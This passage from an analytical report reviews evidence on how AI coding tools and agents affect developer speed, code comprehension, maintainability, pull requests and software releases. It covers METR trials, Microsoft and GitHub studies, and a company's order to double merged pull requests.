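Some developers also dropped tasks after random assignment, which distorts the comparison within the trial as well. If people abandon long tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks left in the no-AI group are shorter. This lowers the average time without AI and makes AI look slower than it is. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

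Finally, developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Counting all the waiting time made AI look slower, and counting none of it may have made AI look too fast. Some also said the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, and a measure of time alone leaves out those differences.

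Lower pay made these problems worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, and a developer willing to do slow, AI-free work at the old rate might refuse at the new one. METR thinks the pay cut contributed to the refusals, but that rising expectations of AI were the main reason. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrected posts that presented the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The change from +19% to −18% also doesn't measure how much the tools had improved, because the pay changed between the trials and the ten developers who came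 back may have been unusually willing to work without AI.

The lower-bound argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the earlier trial had shown that they could be very wrong about its effect. The blogger TFD (2026) checked this with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, against 5% on the rest and 6% overall. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, which supports METR's reading, but the gap was modest. TFD then estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the sample. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and did not offer the figure as a best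 guess.

Some developers refuse to work without AI, which suggests that people who know the tools value them highly. This doesn't show that the tools make them faster, because they could be just as attached to tools that only made their work easier. It also isn't evidence about engineers who would rather not use AI, who are the people a mandate targets.

### Trials of agents in 2026

Randomized trials have not kept up with AI coding tools. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reported that every study in the literature it reviewed had examined either code completion or conversational assistance. That slightly overstates the gap, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. Still, the closest thing to a trial of modern agents on professional work is METR's compromised follow-up.

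RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI had 20 experienced Copilot users solve realistic tasks with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, in random order. That design can show which tool is better, but not whether either is better than working without AI.

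In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied how well people understand the code they hand in. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know that a test would follow. They then answered twelve questions about their own code without looking at it, and all had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot.

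Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on questions about their code. Their lead largely disappeared when they had to extend the game. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse at extending it. This comparison is weaker because the agent affected accuracy, so the matched groups no longer differ only by chance. Comprehension was lowest among students who pasted in the instructions as prompts and accepted edits automatically. Most students still preferred the agent.

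PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports on an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers learned a new programming library, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, against 67% for the others, and finished only slightly sooner.

Both experiments were short, and the one with students used GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. A better agent might write a better game, but students still might not read its code. The findings matter for mandates because a company under pressure relies on its engineers to catch the agent's mistakes, and they may understand less of the code than if they had written it themselves. It is plausible that pressure makes engineers accept more edits without reading them, but neither experiment tested this.

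### Maintainability: Echoes of AI

Speed trials mostly don't measure quality. Cui and colleagues' only measure of it, for example, was the share of builds (automatic attempts to assemble the software) that succeeded. Borg and colleagues report that this share fell at Accenture but did not change in the three companies' pooled data. Even careful inspection of finished code can't show directly whether the next engineer will struggle with it, so Borg and colleagues tested this by giving the code to someone else.

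The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions for a new feature in a small Java web application, 39 written with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without using AI. If AI leaves hidden problems in code, developers who inherit AI-assisted code should take longer or produce worse code themselves.

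Inheriting AI-assisted code had no clear effect on developers' speed or the maintainability of their code. The median time was 136 minutes for those who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Their average scores on CodeHealth, a maintainability measure from 1 to 10 sold by Borg's employer CodeScene, were 8.49 and 8.44. Automated tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups. More of the developers who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complicated piece of it worse (55% against 31%), but more of them also removed such a problem altogether (20% against 9%).

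This result is good evidence against a large penalty for maintainers and weak evidence against a moderate one. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Their confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and a 38-minute slowdown would add about 22% to the other group's median. Another 150 people assigned to the second phase never submitted a working solution. Many of them probably never started, but if confusing code drove some away, the comparison would not include that effect.

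The first phase was not randomized either. People who already liked AI assistants used them, so that nobody would be tempted to break the rules, and the group working without AI included more advanced Java programmers. That imbalance should have made the AI-assisted code look worse, so the absence of a penalty is slightly more reassuring. Without randomization, the 30.7% shorter median time with AI in this phase is only a correlation.

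The setting also limits how widely the result applies. The application had about 2,500 lines, and Borg and colleagues saw no participant hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. One participant with AI added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, while the longest solution written without AI added 660. The longer solution scored well on CodeHealth, but someone would have to maintain all of it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026) reported that agent-written code can affect later maintenance, but cautioned against reading this as a case against agents in general. The absence of a penalty for assisted code in 2024 therefore can't be assumed to hold for code that an agent writes alone.

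### The missing experiment on compulsion

None of these trials randomly assigned developers to an AI mandate or a deadline. Cui and colleagues randomized access to a tool that developers could ignore. Becker and colleagues randomized permission to use AI, and developers used none in 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Paradis and colleagues told one group to use AI, which is closer to a mandate, but the instruction covered a single task and the engineers had agreed to take part. In the web-server trial, faster work earned more money, and the students who built the game had a time limit, but in both cases the pressure was the same for everyone. Basten and colleagues did vary pressure in their experiments with unrealistic deadlines, but without AI tools.

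Developers in these trials could choose when to use AI, so the results could overstate or understate the effect of a mandate. Developers who can choose will skip AI on some tasks where it is useless. A usage target would push them to use it there too, so a mandate may deliver less than the trials suggest. But developers may also skip AI where it would have helped, out of habit or because they haven't learned how to use it, and in that case a mandate could deliver more.

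To settle this, a company with 80 engineering teams, all with the same tools and training, could randomly assign each team to one of four sets of rules for a year: a weekly AI usage target, an output target of 50% more merged pull requests, both targets, or neither. The figures below are invented and show defects per thousand changed lines.

| | No output target | Output target |
|---|---|---|
| **No usage target** | 2.0 | 2.6 |
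| **Usage target** | 2.1 | 3.4 |

With these numbers, the usage target alone would add 0.1 defects and the output target alone 0.6. If the effects simply added up, teams with both targets would have 2.7 defects, but they have 3.4. The remaining 0.7 would come from combining the targets, as one would expect if engineers with no time to spare must also use a tool that doesn't suit the task. If the case for mandates were right, the results would differ. For example, teams with a usage target would have fewer defects once they had learned the tools.

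Because every team keeps its AI tools, the trial would avoid the refusals to work without them that spoiled METR's follow-up. It should randomize teams rather than individuals, because engineers review each other's code and a target for one would affect the others. This leaves 80 independent units, however many people work on the teams, so the trial could detect only fairly large effects.

The company could record working hours, trace defects to the changes that caused them for at least six months, and survey engineers on their sense of control, rather than count merged pull requests. It could also adapt the method of Borg and colleagues by paying outside developers to extend a random sample of each group's code. After the year, it could lift the targets and see which teams kept using AI.

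Companies can run randomized trials of AI coding mandates. Microsoft, Accenture and the third company in Cui and colleagues' study randomized tool access as part of their ordinary business. Threatening randomly chosen employees with dismissal would be unethical, so the harshest mandates would stay untested. A company that intends to impose a target on everyone could still randomize the order in which teams come under it. The comparison would last only until the final team joined, so a rollout over a few weeks would be too short to catch defects that take months to appear.

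## From code written to software released

Randomized trials mostly time people on single tasks, so they can't show whether faster coding leads to more finished software over months of ordinary work. Usage records can help, though the comparisons are weaker because people choose when to use AI. Researchers who linked records of AI use and code have mostly found large increases in coding activity. In the biggest study, of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, software releases increased much less than coding activity.

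### Busy weeks at Microsoft

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, studied 16,223 software engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation over 43 weeks of 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot by adding up its suggestions, the engineer's prompts and the suggestions the engineer accepted. About a third of these weekly totals were zero. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heavy use (165 interactions or more) than in their weeks without Copilot, for the same measured coding time.

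Engineers who use Copilot a lot may simply be more skilled, so the study compared each engineer only with herself. Busy weeks are harder to deal with. An engineer facing a deadline works longer, so she uses Copilot more and also finishes more pull requests, and a plain comparison of her weeks would credit Copilot with the result of her long hours. Heilman and colleagues tried to remove this with the following model:

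log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + Copilot

The engineer term is each person's usual output, and the week term covers anything that affected everyone that week, such as a holiday. Microsoft's monitoring software recorded the hours. The Copilot term is 0 in a week without Copilot, 0.190 in a week of light use, 0.332 in a week of moderate use and 0.340 in a week of heavy use.

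Suppose an engineer completes four pull requests in a week without Copilot. In another week she codes for ten more hours and uses Copilot heavily. Under the model, the extra hours alone would bring her to 4.9 pull requests, and heavy Copilot use would multiply that by 1.405, giving 6.9. Her output would be 73% higher than in the first week, but only the increase from 4.9 to 6.9 counts as Copilot's effect. If Copilot also lets her finish the same work in fewer hours, the estimate omits that benefit and may be too low for that reason.

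Heilman and colleagues then tested whether something other than Copilot had caused the increase. A team deadline should raise everyone's output, but in weeks when an engineer used Copilot heavily, her teammates produced only 1–2% more pull requests. If general enthusiasm for AI were the cause, use of Microsoft's assistant in Word, Excel and Teams should also go with more pull requests, but the two had almost no relation. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so they were not writing more by reviewing less.

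The increase was largest among pull requests touching seven or more files, at 70% in heavy weeks. If engineers had been splitting their work, it should have been largest among those touching a single file. Leaving out changes that consisted only of settings or documentation also made the increase larger. These are good reasons to doubt that splitting or trivial work explains the result for these engineers, though people with a target to meet may behave differently.

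The model can't adjust for differences in the kind of work. In one week an engineer might spend 20 hours adding a form that resembles six existing forms, which is quick work and suits Copilot. The next week she might spend 20 hours looking for an intermittent fault, use Copilot little and complete one pull request. Her hours are the same, so the model would attribute the difference in output to Copilot. Heilman and colleagues name easier tasks and bursts of motivation as the remaining threats to validity. Their measure of use may add to the problem. Copilot makes suggestions as people type, so an hour of writing new code counts as heavier use than an hour of reading old code, even if the engineer ignores every suggestion.

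An executive can also learn little from this result about what a usage target would do. Heilman and colleagues point out that only a randomized experiment could directly show what happens when a company makes an engineer use Copilot more. Even if the whole estimate were causal, the extra benefit would soon run out. Moderate use, from 42 to 164 interactions a week, was associated with 39.4% more pull requests, so raising an engineer's use from 100 interactions to 300 would add almost nothing.

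All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and their analysis uses internal records that outsiders can't easily check. The study also measured only completed pull requests, so it can't show whether the additional code was good.

### Command-line agents in early 2026

A second Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), examined the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two newer agents that engineers run by typing commands. The researchers took engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January 2026 and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without the tools. They based the estimate on engineers who never used the tools, whose output had tracked the adopters' over the previous 15 months.

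From January to April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect, as they should have. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the figure is for adding agents to older AI tools. But the adopters were volunteers who started early, and a project that got busier in January could have raised both their use of agents and their output.

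The rollout also offers evidence on whether companies need to make engineers use AI tools. Where more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as where none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. People may have learned from colleagues, similar people may have ended up in the same teams, or managers may have told their staff to use it. If learning explains much of the pattern, a company can spread the tools by making their use visible. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that working for a company that sells AI tools may have shaped their study, and call the effect on quality the pressing open question.

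### A public agency with no measurable gain

By contrast, *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant change in developers' commit activity after they adopted Copilot at one customer. The study analysed 26,317 commits over two years at NAV IT, the technology department of Norway's labour and welfare administration, from 25 developers who used Copilot and 14 who did not. The Copilot users were more active than the others, but they had been so before they got the tool. They still felt more productive after adopting it.

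The Norwegian result doesn't contradict the Microsoft results as much as it seems to. Commit counts vary a lot from week to week, and with only 25 users a modest gain could easily go unnoticed. Heilman and colleagues also compared weeks of heavy Copilot use with weeks of no use, whereas the Norwegian study compared ordinary work before and after adoption. Averaging the Microsoft estimates over all weeks, including those without Copilot, gives a gain of about 23%, close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found when they randomized access to a similar tool.

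Still, Copilot did not greatly change output at NAV IT, an agency that does not sell AI coding tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a similar result from three agile teams, whose commit volume did not change after they adopted AI. They warn that seasonal changes can distort such before-and-after comparisons. Even so, a company that bases a target on Microsoft's figures assumes that its engineers, code and habits resemble Microsoft's.

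### Following the work to a release

All these studies count activity well before a customer sees anything, and activity at the start of the process is easy to produce and discard. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from JetBrains code editors, comparing 400 regular users of the company's AI assistant with 400 people who never used it. The number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among the others. Deletions also grew much faster among AI users, by 102 a month against about 8. The AI users chose to adopt the assistant, so the two groups might have diverged anyway, and JetBrains, which sells the assistant, employs most of the researchers. Still, the rise in deletions shows why the amount of code written can be a poor guide to the amount kept.

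In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further. They combined public GitHub activity with confidential Microsoft records of Copilot use, and dated each developer's adoption of each tool. For Claude Code, they used the day a developer first saved a change to the instruction file that the tool reads.

For a developer who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who had opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and never visibly adopted any of the tools. They picked the person whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to hers, then compared her weeks around June 2025 with that person's weeks around June 2024. Developers often start using a tool when they start a project, so comparing her with someone who was inactive at the time would have overstated the tool's effect. They used people from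 a year earlier because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

Demirer and colleagues used difference-in-differences, measuring each person's output against their own earlier average. The two groups followed parallel trends before adoption, which supports the comparison. In the week of adoption, users of interactive agents made 259% more commits, probably because they were experimenting, so the researchers relied on weeks 21 to 30.

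They also ran placebo tests, applying the same method to two tools that contain no AI. One was GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and the other was Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run and whose adoption also leaves a file behind. Both produced an early burst of commits. The long-run effect of GitHub Pro was indistinguishable from zero, while Docker users still made 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so it is an upper limit on how much the method exaggerates.

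The table gives the percentage change in weeks 21 to 30. Demirer and colleagues calculated the combined figure by adding the figures for the three generations of tools.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined, rounded | Docker (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 | 183 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 | 68 |
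| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 | 23 |
| Pull requests opened | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 | 22 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 | 4 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | no estimate | 30 | 12 |

With all three generations of AI coding tools combined (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents), commits rise by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. These combined estimates assume that the effects add up, although the autocomplete users adopted the tools in 2022 and were about three times as active as the 2025 agent users. Interactive agents alone are associated with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. There is no separate release estimate for autonomous agents because the agent's and the person's contributions to a project's release can't be separated in the data.

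The comparison with Docker strongly supports an effect on commits. Even if Docker caused none of the 23% increase among its users, interactive agents would still have raised commits by 86%. The evidence on releases is much weaker. Docker users had 12% more releases, a larger increase than autocomplete users had, and subtracting it from the 20% for interactive agents leaves 8%. The change in releases also varied widely by tool, with a 29% rise among Claude Code users but hardly any among those who adopted Copilot's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

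### Whose gains these are

The percentages in the table are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so small contributors count as much as large ones. If a hobbyist goes from one commit a week to two while a professional goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the two together make only 11% more commits.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the effect of interactive agents separately for each tenth of their sample, sorted by earlier output. Pull requests rose by 262% among the developers who had opened the fewest and by 9% among those who had opened the most. Releases did not change among the tenth who had made the most releases beforehand. Full-time engineers at a company probably resemble the busiest developers more than the occasional ones, so their gains are likely to fall short of the headline figures.

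Demirer and colleagues had to leave most developers out of the release calculation because those developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption. Part of the decline down the table could therefore come from measuring different people. The figure also counts only formal, numbered versions published on GitHub, and many companies deploy changes to a website several times a day without publishing one.

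The table also counts all pull requests opened by people or agents, whether or not they were merged. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. The average number of pull requests opened rose from 5.1 to 6.3, while the average number merged slipped from 4.1 to 3.9, so the share merged fell from roughly four in five to three in five. The comparison had no control group for this measure, and most projects had no pull requests in a typical period, so a few active projects drive the averages. Across GitHub as a whole, Demirer and colleagues found that since early 2025 the number of merged pull requests has grown faster than its earlier trend.

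The data are also a poor sample of company work. In Microsoft's records for November 2025, only 24% of people who used GitHub's autonomous agent did so in any public project. The rest used it only on private code, which the study could not observe. The study also provides little evidence on quality, which it infers only from how much people rate or download apps.

Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025. It rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November. Early autocomplete users, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than experience. If they are right, an engineer who waits to start practising with AI loses less than the case for mandates assumes, though the comparison involves different tools and people.

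### The weak-link model

If each change takes an hour to check, that limits an engineer's output however fast she writes code. Demirer and colleagues extended this weak-link idea to six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding what to include.

The main quantity in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to the bicycle case. Writing more code therefore does little for a company that doesn't add people to review, test and finish it.

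If the input from the stage before grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Consider a single stage at which code and human effort have equal weight, so θ = 0.5. The formula becomes

G = [0.5/A³ + 0.5]^(−1/3)

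Doubling the code makes the bracket 0.5625 and G about 1.21, so output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code makes the bracket 0.5005 and raises output by 26%. As A grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and G approaches 1.26, so no increase in code can raise output by more than 26%.

Demirer and colleagues' model has several such stages in a row, with a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5 on the earlier stage. They chose the two numbers to match the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. Starting from 228% more lines, the model predicts 54% more files (51% measured), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%). In the model, unlimited code would raise releases by less than half a percentage point more, because the later stages already limit releases almost completely.

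The fit is good, but it's weak evidence for the mechanism. The model has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to only five figures, which mostly decline, and other causes could produce a similar decline. For instance, agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates line counts without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the elasticity as suggestive.

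Agents increased pull requests and releases more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. With the same two numbers, 741% more lines should give about 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases, but the measured gains were 65% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising a change for the reviewer. If so, those stages will limit releases less as tools take over more of the work. Their records end in March 2026 and every developer in them had adopted a tool by December 2025, so the gap between code and releases may already be narrower.

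### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also examined how much new software appeared in four places where people get it. New apps in Apple's App Store numbered between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, new apps fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New projects on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

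For the other three, Demirer and colleagues totaled the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They counted ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads, and downloads for the other two. Total use of new apps was roughly flat on Apple and Google between 2024 and 2025, and on Chrome it kept falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

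Either many of the additional apps are not very good, or people have too little attention to find them. The data don't show which, and a year may be too short for new products to find their users. Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the evidence rules out the main ways the new apps could have benefited consumers, because ratings and downloads are rough proxies for value. For example, a scheduling app that one clinic relies on every day might never collect ten ratings.

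The app stores also leave out most of the work that mandates cover. Engineers at an established company mainly improve existing products, and the refund page that a shop owner asked for would not count as a new app. Software built for other businesses or for a company's own staff rarely appears in these stores either. Output can double without any visible increase in use, so these companies need to measure use directly.

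### Targets set early in the chain

An order to double merged pull requests, like the one given at the company that He and colleagues studied, sets a target in the middle of this chain. If the additional pull requests are as useful as the earlier ones and everyone puts the same effort as before into the later stages, the two numbers fitted to autocomplete give a 43% increase in projects and a 25% increase in releases. The true figures for a given company could be quite different, but there is no reason to expect releases to double.

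Targets that measure earlier stages of development are worse guides to how much software gets released. Brian Armstrong's goal of having AI write half of Coinbase's code applies to the first stage, where gains are largest and least informative. A minimum number of tokens or queries measures how much engineers use AI, which can rise without any new code being written.

The model also suggests that the time AI saves is better spent on reviewing, testing and finishing code than on writing more of it. In the single-stage example, an engineer who has already doubled her code could double it again, raising the total gain in output from 21% to 25%. If she instead kept the code at twice its old level and put 50% more effort into the other work, the total gain would be 68%. A pull-request target rewards only the first choice, so an engineer protecting her own figures would give the company less output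 than she could have, even if she did every change carefully.

Setting targets for releases or customer use instead of code written doesn't fully solve this. Releases are rare, so one engineer's count provides little information, and a team can raise its count by splitting releases as easily as by splitting pull requests. How much customers use a feature depends on pricing, marketing and the original idea as well as on the code. These measures work better for judging a product over a year than an engineer over a month.

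The share of additional pull requests that reaches customers also depends on the company. Few stages need more human effort if automated tests catch most mistakes and each merged change goes live within minutes. But when changes must wait for a security review, a legal check and a monthly release date, doubling the number of pull requests may only lengthen the queue.

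## A company that ordered its engineers to double output

In June 2025, a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses emailed its several hundred engineers an order to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The email later became public. The company gave its records of code changes and AI use to He and colleagues but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026, two months before the deadline, the engineers had more than doubled that number. The records are good evidence of where the extra changes came from and who checked them, but weak evidence of the order's effect.

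### How far output rose

From January to April 2025, before the order, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Hiring doesn't explain this, because the average for the 246 developers who were active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3. The measure named in the order, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who merged nothing, rose by a factor of 2.31. The company was also growing, and its total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1.

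Spending on AI rose far more steeply than the number of pull requests. The average developer used $42 of Claude Code tokens in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, so the token cost of each one went from under $2 to about $19. Those figures exclude Cursor and the time people spent writing and reviewing. The company set no limit on AI spending, and $856 is small compared with an engineer's monthly pay. But a manager who measured output by token use would have thought it had risen twentyfold.

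### Comparing colleagues month by month

To separate AI from everything else that changed at the company, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using AI at different times. Some had used Cursor for months before the order, and many more started using AI after it. The main analysis covers 564 developers who were active in at least three months, and 113 of them never appear in the logs of either Cursor or Claude Code. This makes possible a staggered difference-in-differences design, which lines developers up by their own first month of AI use rather than by the date of the order. In simpler notation than theirs, the preferred model is

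log(pull requests) = developer + month + β × AI + s × log(1 + AI lines so far)

The variable AI is 1 in months when the developer uses one of the tools and 0 otherwise. The first two terms account for each developer's usual output and company-wide changes, as in the Microsoft study of Copilot. The last term lets the gain grow with the number of lines AI has written for the developer up to the previous month.

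Suppose an engineer starts using Claude Code in October 2025 and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, or 1.5 times as many. Over the same months, colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 24, or 1.2 times as many. Because the model works in logarithms, it divides the first ratio by the second, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.25 times as many pull requests.

In the months before developers first used AI, their output did not rise relative to the comparison group's, which supports the method. But this check can't rule out another change that began in the same month as AI use. For example, an eager engineer might install Claude Code and start working evenings in the same week.

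Another problem is that early starters become part of the comparison for later ones. If an engineer who started in March is still improving in October, subtracting her improvement makes the October starter's gain look too small. He and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two estimators that compare each new user only with developers who hadn't yet started using AI or never did.

| Method | Effect of a developer's own AI use on pull requests |
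|---|---|
| One step at first use, with a single before-and-after term for the June 2025 order | 1.42 times |
| One step at first use, with a term for every month | 1.22 times |
| Step plus accumulated use, with a term for every month (preferred) | 1.46 times |
| One step, compared only with developers not yet using AI (Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator) | 1.18 times, not statistically significant |
| One step, compared only with developers not yet using AI (imputation estimator) | 1.14 times, borderline |

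The example of the March and October starters suggests that the cleaner comparison should give a higher estimate, but it gave a lower one. By early 2026 almost everyone used AI, so the comparison relied on the few developers not recorded as AI users, whose output was also rising steeply. Some of them may have been using AI too. Of the 113 developers missing from the tool logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-created. When He and colleagues counted those 36 as AI users, the first estimate in the table rose from 1.42 to 1.51. The cleaner estimates may therefore be too low, but they are the reason to treat 1.46 as a reasonable reading of the data and not as a firm result.

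### What the estimates add up to

Output changed very little at the date of the order. In the model with a single before-and-after term, output was about 10% higher after June 2025, separate from any effect of a developer starting to use AI. Once He and colleagues also accounted for accumulated use, that increase was no longer distinguishable from zero.

In the preferred model, starting to use AI raises a developer's output by about 12%, and accumulated use accounts for the rest of the 1.46-fold increase. Using a logarithm in the formula means assuming that early lines matter most. With the fitted slope of 0.025, a developer's first 1,000 AI-written lines add about 19% to her output, and the next 49,000 add about 10%. Replacing the logarithm with other functions gave total increases of 1.40-fold to 1.59-fold.

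The gain depended more on how much developers used AI than on how long they had used it. On average, it appeared in the first month and then changed little. Output was 1.32 times the expected level after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. This fits poorly with the productivity J-curve, since pull requests showed no early dip and no clear later upswing. It also weakens the idea that developers improve with time alone. However, developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so part of the link between use and output may come from output increasing measured use.

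Throughput rose by a raw factor of 2.09, about 1.43 times the factor of 1.46 attributed to developers' own AI use in the model. The remaining increase affected everyone at once, mostly in early 2026. It could come from better models, automated reviewers, AI tools outside the logs, growing pressure as the deadline approached, or something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The lower end of that range depends on the preferred model being right, and would be nearer 1.2 under the estimators with the cleaner comparison group.

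### Who gained and where

Individual developers differed widely from the average. He et al. sorted AI users by how heavily they later used the tools. The top quarter opened about three times as many pull requests as expected, average users opened 5% to 26% more, and light users opened no more than before.

The data don't support requiring light users to use more AI. Heavy users had their threefold gain from the first month, before they'd had much time to practise. Their output before adoption had also swung between about half and almost twice its level in the month just before they started, which suggests that their work changes a lot from month to month. As at Microsoft, the kind of work may explain both the heavy AI use and the many pull requests, and using more tokens wouldn't change the work that a light user has to do.

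The effect of AI depended more on the age of the code than on the engineer's rank. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's throughput by 44%. In older ones, the increase was 12% and could easily be chance. The difference between the two effects was too large to be chance. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. The pattern fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers working on large, old projects were slower with AI.

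By contrast, the gains of junior and senior engineers did not differ significantly. The estimates were 27% for the lowest grade, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the grade above senior. Managers gained 86%, probably because many of them had been writing little code.

These averages show that a single target is harder for some engineers to meet than for others. An engineer whose output rises by 44% thanks to AI still needs another 39% to double it (2 ÷ 1.44), while one who gains 12% in an old repository needs another 79%. Austin's model of deadlines predicts the most shortcuts in this situation. However, the order set one figure for the whole organisation, so colleagues with newer code can make up the difference in the average.

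Demirer and colleagues had found in public GitHub data that better models raised the gain from AI. He and colleagues tested for the same effect by checking whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They didn't, but after the last of these releases only 36 developers had any month without recorded AI use, so the comparison was very imprecise. The month terms would also have absorbed the effect of a model that helped everyone in the same month. The test therefore doesn't contradict the GitHub finding.

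### Signs of gaming

He and colleagues looked for split changes, trivial padding and longer hours, and found little sign of the first two.

They first checked the timing. An inflated count should have jumped across the company soon after June 2025, but it didn't. Developers' gains started when they began using AI. This is reassuring about the first months but less so about the later ones, because the steepest company-wide rise came in early 2026, as the twelve-month deadline drew near. Better AI models would have produced that pattern, but so would engineers who changed their habits late, under growing pressure.

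The size of the pull requests is stronger evidence against splitting, which would have made them smaller. The median grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. At April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer changed about 2.2 times as many lines a month as before and opened about 1.8 times as many pull requests, while the number of files in each one stayed the same. These figures rule out splitting as the main explanation, but they are also consistent with AI writing more code for the same feature.

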